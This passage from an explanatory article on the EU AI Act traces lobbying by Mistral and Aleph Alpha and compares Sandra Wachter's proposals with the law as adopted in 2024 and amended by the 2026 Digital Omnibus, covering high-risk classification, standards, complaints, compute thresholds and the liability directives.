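In France, the central figure is Cédric O, who was Macron's digital minister until 2022 and then became a co-owner of Mistral and an adviser to it. He led the company's relations with the EU, helped organise a June 2023 open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's text, and warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory recalls that O had said "we need more regulation" when he was a minister. It also reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues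 in government.

Mistral also had access to President Macron, who invited it to dinner with another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. His remark does not show that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its head, Jonas Andrulis, also joined the whole cabinet at its August retreat. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued for regulating only the applications of foundation models, a position the government later took. Aleph Alpha told TIME that it had advised lawmakers on what the technology could do.

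Mensch told TIME that Mistral had publicly opposed rules for foundation models and that he was happy regulators were starting to agree. He argued that rules for applications were the only way to stop American companies from shaping regulation in their own favour. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was being prepared during the negotiations, and Green members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. They did not claim to have established either point. Wachter had spoken two months before the partnership was announced.

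Hacker explained the governments' position without mentioning lobbying. He thought it was no coincidence that the countries with companies hoping to succeed in foundation models wanted light rules. He also suspected that these governments wanted to show venture capitalists that Europe offered more than regulation. He approved of that aim but would have pursued it through subsidies and safe harbours, which are technical rules that protect a company from legal trouble if it follows them.

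His explanation is compatible with Wachter's. A government that wants a national champion will give its managers access and tend to believe what they say. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had that access and asked for roughly what the governments proposed, so it was fair to say that they "probably" had some influence. It is much harder to know whether the French and German governments would have acted differently without them. France had favoured binding duties in 2022, but that was before ChatGPT appeared and before France had a model maker worth protecting.

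Wachter said that lawmakers had unfortunately heard too little from scientists, whom she considered good to consult because they can be neutral and present their research independently. The meeting counts fit her complaint, since most of the meetings were with companies. However, she and Hacker had both spoken to a Bundestag committee, and Hacker had advised the European Parliament. Consulting more scientists would not necessarily have brought her side more support either, as her disagreement with Luxburg in June had shown.

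## Her warnings about the compromise and what the law kept

Wachter presented her wish list on 7 December 2023, a day before the deal. She had suggested that the negotiators could wait until January, but they did not, though work on the text continued for weeks. By the time the probable final version leaked on 22 January 2024, they had loosened some of the facial recognition limits announced in December, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the transcript of a second press briefing. Meyer reported many critics of the deal in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* (2023), but no comment by Wachter from those weeks is known.

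The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Wachter's points compare with the two versions as follows:

| What Wachter wanted | The law as adopted in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No easy way out of the high-risk class | Article 6(3) has an exemption, but not for systems that profile people; Article 6(4) requires a written assessment and registration | Same exemption, less information in the public register |
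| Less reliance on self-assessment | Developers assess most listed high-risk systems themselves | Same method; duties delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| A right of complaint for citizens and NGOs | Article 85 gives it to everyone; Article 86 adds a right to an explanation | Complaints possible; explanations depend on the delayed high-risk rules |
| A test of risk, not just of computing power | Article 51 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models | Not changed by the Omnibus |
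| Emotion recognition at least high-risk, perhaps banned at work and in education | Article 5 bans it there, with medical and safety exceptions; Annex III lists other uses as high-risk | Ban in force since February 2025 |
| A ban on predictive policing | Article 5 contains a partial ban | In force since February 2025 |
| Election influence as a high-risk use | Listed in Annex III | Duties start in December 2027 |
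| Platform recommender systems as high-risk | Not listed | Still not listed |
| Binding rules for foundation models | Articles 53 and 55, with fines under Article 101 | The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| More attention to the liability laws | Left to separate directives | One withdrawn, the other due in national law by 9 December 2026 |

### The way out of the high-risk class

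The Commission's original draft automatically classed a system as high-risk if it was for a listed use. Wachter thought this was a very good default. She disliked the filter that negotiators had since added because it gave developers a second chance to escape that classification. She expected the filter to cause legal uncertainty and, unless lawmakers kept it narrow, evasion. She particularly disliked letting developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

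The adopted filter is in Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces. A system for a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
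- prepare for an assessment.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work.

The hiring tool that scores applications from 0 to 100 therefore stays high-risk, whatever its developer thinks. A program that only removes duplicate applications is probably exempt. Cases in between are harder, such as a program that summarises each application in five lines for a recruiter. Its developer could call this preparation, but a summary that mentions a career break and leaves out a prize may determine who gets an interview.

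The developer makes the first decision in such a case. It has to write down its reasons before selling the program, enter the program in an EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request. Under the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2024), an authority can also fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Parliament's June 2023 text also had a filter, but it required developers to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. The final law dropped this step, so Wachter got a fairly narrow filter, but also the self-assessment she had warned against.

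The uncertainty she predicted remains. The law required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft in May.

The Omnibus did not change the filter but shortened the database entry. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that a developer originally had to include a short summary of why its system was not high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which gives the amended text, no longer includes this requirement. A journalist can now see that the developer of the summarising program relied on the exemption for preparatory tasks, but not why it thought the exemption applied. Lawmakers wanted to cut costs, but the saving can't be large because developers must still write the full assessment.

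### Who writes the standards

A system that stays in the high-risk class must meet requirements that the Act states only in general terms, such as suitable training data, and technical standards supply the details. Wachter said that industry writes most of these standards and developers then certify that they have followed them. She said that only two civil-society organisations took part in the drafting, as observers without a vote.

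The hiring tool takes eight points from women who have been on parental leave. If one in ten female applicants has taken such leave, the average score for women falls by only 0.8 points. The tool would therefore pass a standard that only required developers to compare the averages for men and women and allowed a gap of one point. The developer could honestly declare that it had met the standard, and under the Act, following an official standard creates a presumption of compliance.

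It makes sense to involve companies because they know how these systems work and which tests are practical. EU law also lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves, and an authority can still investigate a system after its developer declares that it complies. But somebody has to choose the permitted gap, and Wachter was right that the people scored by the tool had almost no say in that choice.

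The Act kept this arrangement. Among the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment, as the recitals of the Omnibus confirm. Products such as medical devices follow the rules for their own sector.

Wachter expected the standards to take one or two years. They took longer, and the delay did more immediate damage than their content. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but neither the standards nor many national authorities were ready. The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates are still within the two-to-five-year transition period that Wachter had mentioned to the journalists.

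The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. Hacker criticised this exemption in January 2024 because product safety law normally applies to everything on the market. A company that starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

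### Complaints and explanations

Wachter wanted a right of complaint as a counterweight to self-assessment. Parliament had proposed one in June 2023, and she hoped NGOs could complain in place of citizens.

The law largely gave her what she asked for on this point. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. An NGO is a legal person, and it doesn't have to show that the system harmed it. Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, praised the new rights to complain and to receive an explanation.

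The right to complain is weaker than in Parliament's version, which would also have let people go to court if the authority did not deal with their complaint. Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision. Other remedies remain available, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*. For example, a rejected job applicant could still sue the employer for discrimination.

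When an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Wachter found missing from data protection law in 2017. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so a developer that uses the filter also removes it from everyone its system affects. The classification rules for the listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so the right has little practical effect for now.

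### Emotion recognition, policing, elections and platforms

Wachter found it very problematic that emotion recognition was not even classed as high-risk. The final law follows her suggestion closely. An employer may not use software to detect anger in the voices of its call-centre staff, though using the same software on customers is legal and classed as high-risk. The exceptions for medical and safety purposes could become a loophole if employers describe ordinary monitoring as a safety measure.

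Wachter called a ban on predictive policing a very good idea, but the law included only a partial ban. Freshfields notes that the ban depends on the word "solely". Police may not use only a person's age, address and unemployment to predict that he will commit burglary. They may use a system to support an officer's assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries is generally outside the ban because it does not assess individuals.

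Wachter also supported two of Parliament's additions to the high-risk list. The lawmakers accepted systems intended to influence elections or voting, but excluded tools that only organise a campaign. Because the entry depends on a system's intended use, it doesn't cover a general chatbot that voters happen to ask for advice.

They rejected the other addition, the recommender systems that large platforms use to choose what users see. The Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to assess and reduce their risks. The Omnibus put the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the AI Act, in charge of AI systems built into these platforms. This changes who supervises a recommender system but doesn't make it high-risk.

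### Small models and the compute threshold

The negotiators planned stricter duties for foundation models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the number of calculations used in training. A journalist asked whether this would still make sense once developers could build good models with less computing power. Wachter said she did not care how big a model was if it spread misinformation or discriminated on a massive scale. She said more compute usually meant more harm to the environment and could mean more bias, but this did not make small models safe. She suggested a middle way based on both compute and the risks themselves.

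Hacker agreed that the damage a model can do is what matters. But nobody could yet measure this reliably, so he thought lawmakers needed a substitute. Researchers considered compute a usable one. It would be only a first indicator. Authorities could add a smaller model, and the developer of a larger one could try to show that it was harmless.

The law adopted this solution. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model, as the Act calls a foundation model, belongs to the stricter class if it has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of a model's parameters, the values it adjusts in training, and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion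 tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is below the threshold. If the developer trained it on twice as much text, it would reach 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. Among the models of 2023, Hacker put GPT-3.5 below the threshold and GPT-4 above it. The Spanish presidency had originally proposed a threshold of 10^26, which would probably have excluded GPT-4 too, while Hacker wanted 10^24.

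The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter class, on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it, according to Article 51 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. It can consider how many people and businesses use the model. The Commission accepts that smaller models may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. It must also adjust the threshold when technical progress requires this, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows. This supports Wachter's reply to a question about slow legislation, in which she called the idea that law always lags behind technology "fake news" because the Commission could update the details later.

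However, the Commission can use this power only for a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A small model that does serious harm to a few thousand people would probably not qualify. The Omnibus dealt with one such harm by banning certain AI systems, whatever the size of the underlying model. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. This second part of the ban resembles Wachter's rule for the clay supplier, since it requires developers to prevent misuse they can foresee.

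### A code with duties behind it

In January 2024, Hacker said that the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to binding rules had very probably failed. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. For models below the compute threshold, Article 53 mainly requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Much of this could have gone into the model cards that the governments had proposed. Hacker called these minimum standards "extremely toothless" in his December statement, because they did not require red teaming or protection against cyberattacks. Only developers in the stricter class must test their models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The law does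 not require developers in either class to give independent researchers the access that Wachter and Hacker had wanted.

The most important difference from the governments' plan is that companies refusing to follow a code are still bound by the Act. The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which experts drew up with companies and civil society and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can show compliance through the code or by other adequate means. The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had opposed binding rules in 2023. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it, whereas Twitter escaped its commitments in 2023 by leaving the disinformation code.

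The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wachter said a *lex imperfecta* lacked this kind of penalty.

The Omnibus reduced the code's legal weight by removing the Commission's power to approve it and give it general validity throughout the EU, a power that Hacker had welcomed as "an excellent development". According to the Omnibus's recitals, following a code creates no presumption of compliance, so a company that signs is still accountable to the Commission.

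### The liability laws

Hacker thought one of the two planned laws on compensation, the revised Product Liability Directive, might matter even more to many companies than the AI Act, because it would cover all software and damages claims could ruin a small firm. Wachter regretted the lack of press coverage and thought more public debate could improve both laws.

The EU adopted the Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable when defective software, including AI, injures people, damages their property or destroys their data, but it does not cover discrimination.

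The AI Liability Directive would have made a wider range of claims easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. The woman whom the hiring tool marked down for her parental leave therefore has to rely on existing discrimination law, without the directive's help in proving that the AI caused her rejection.
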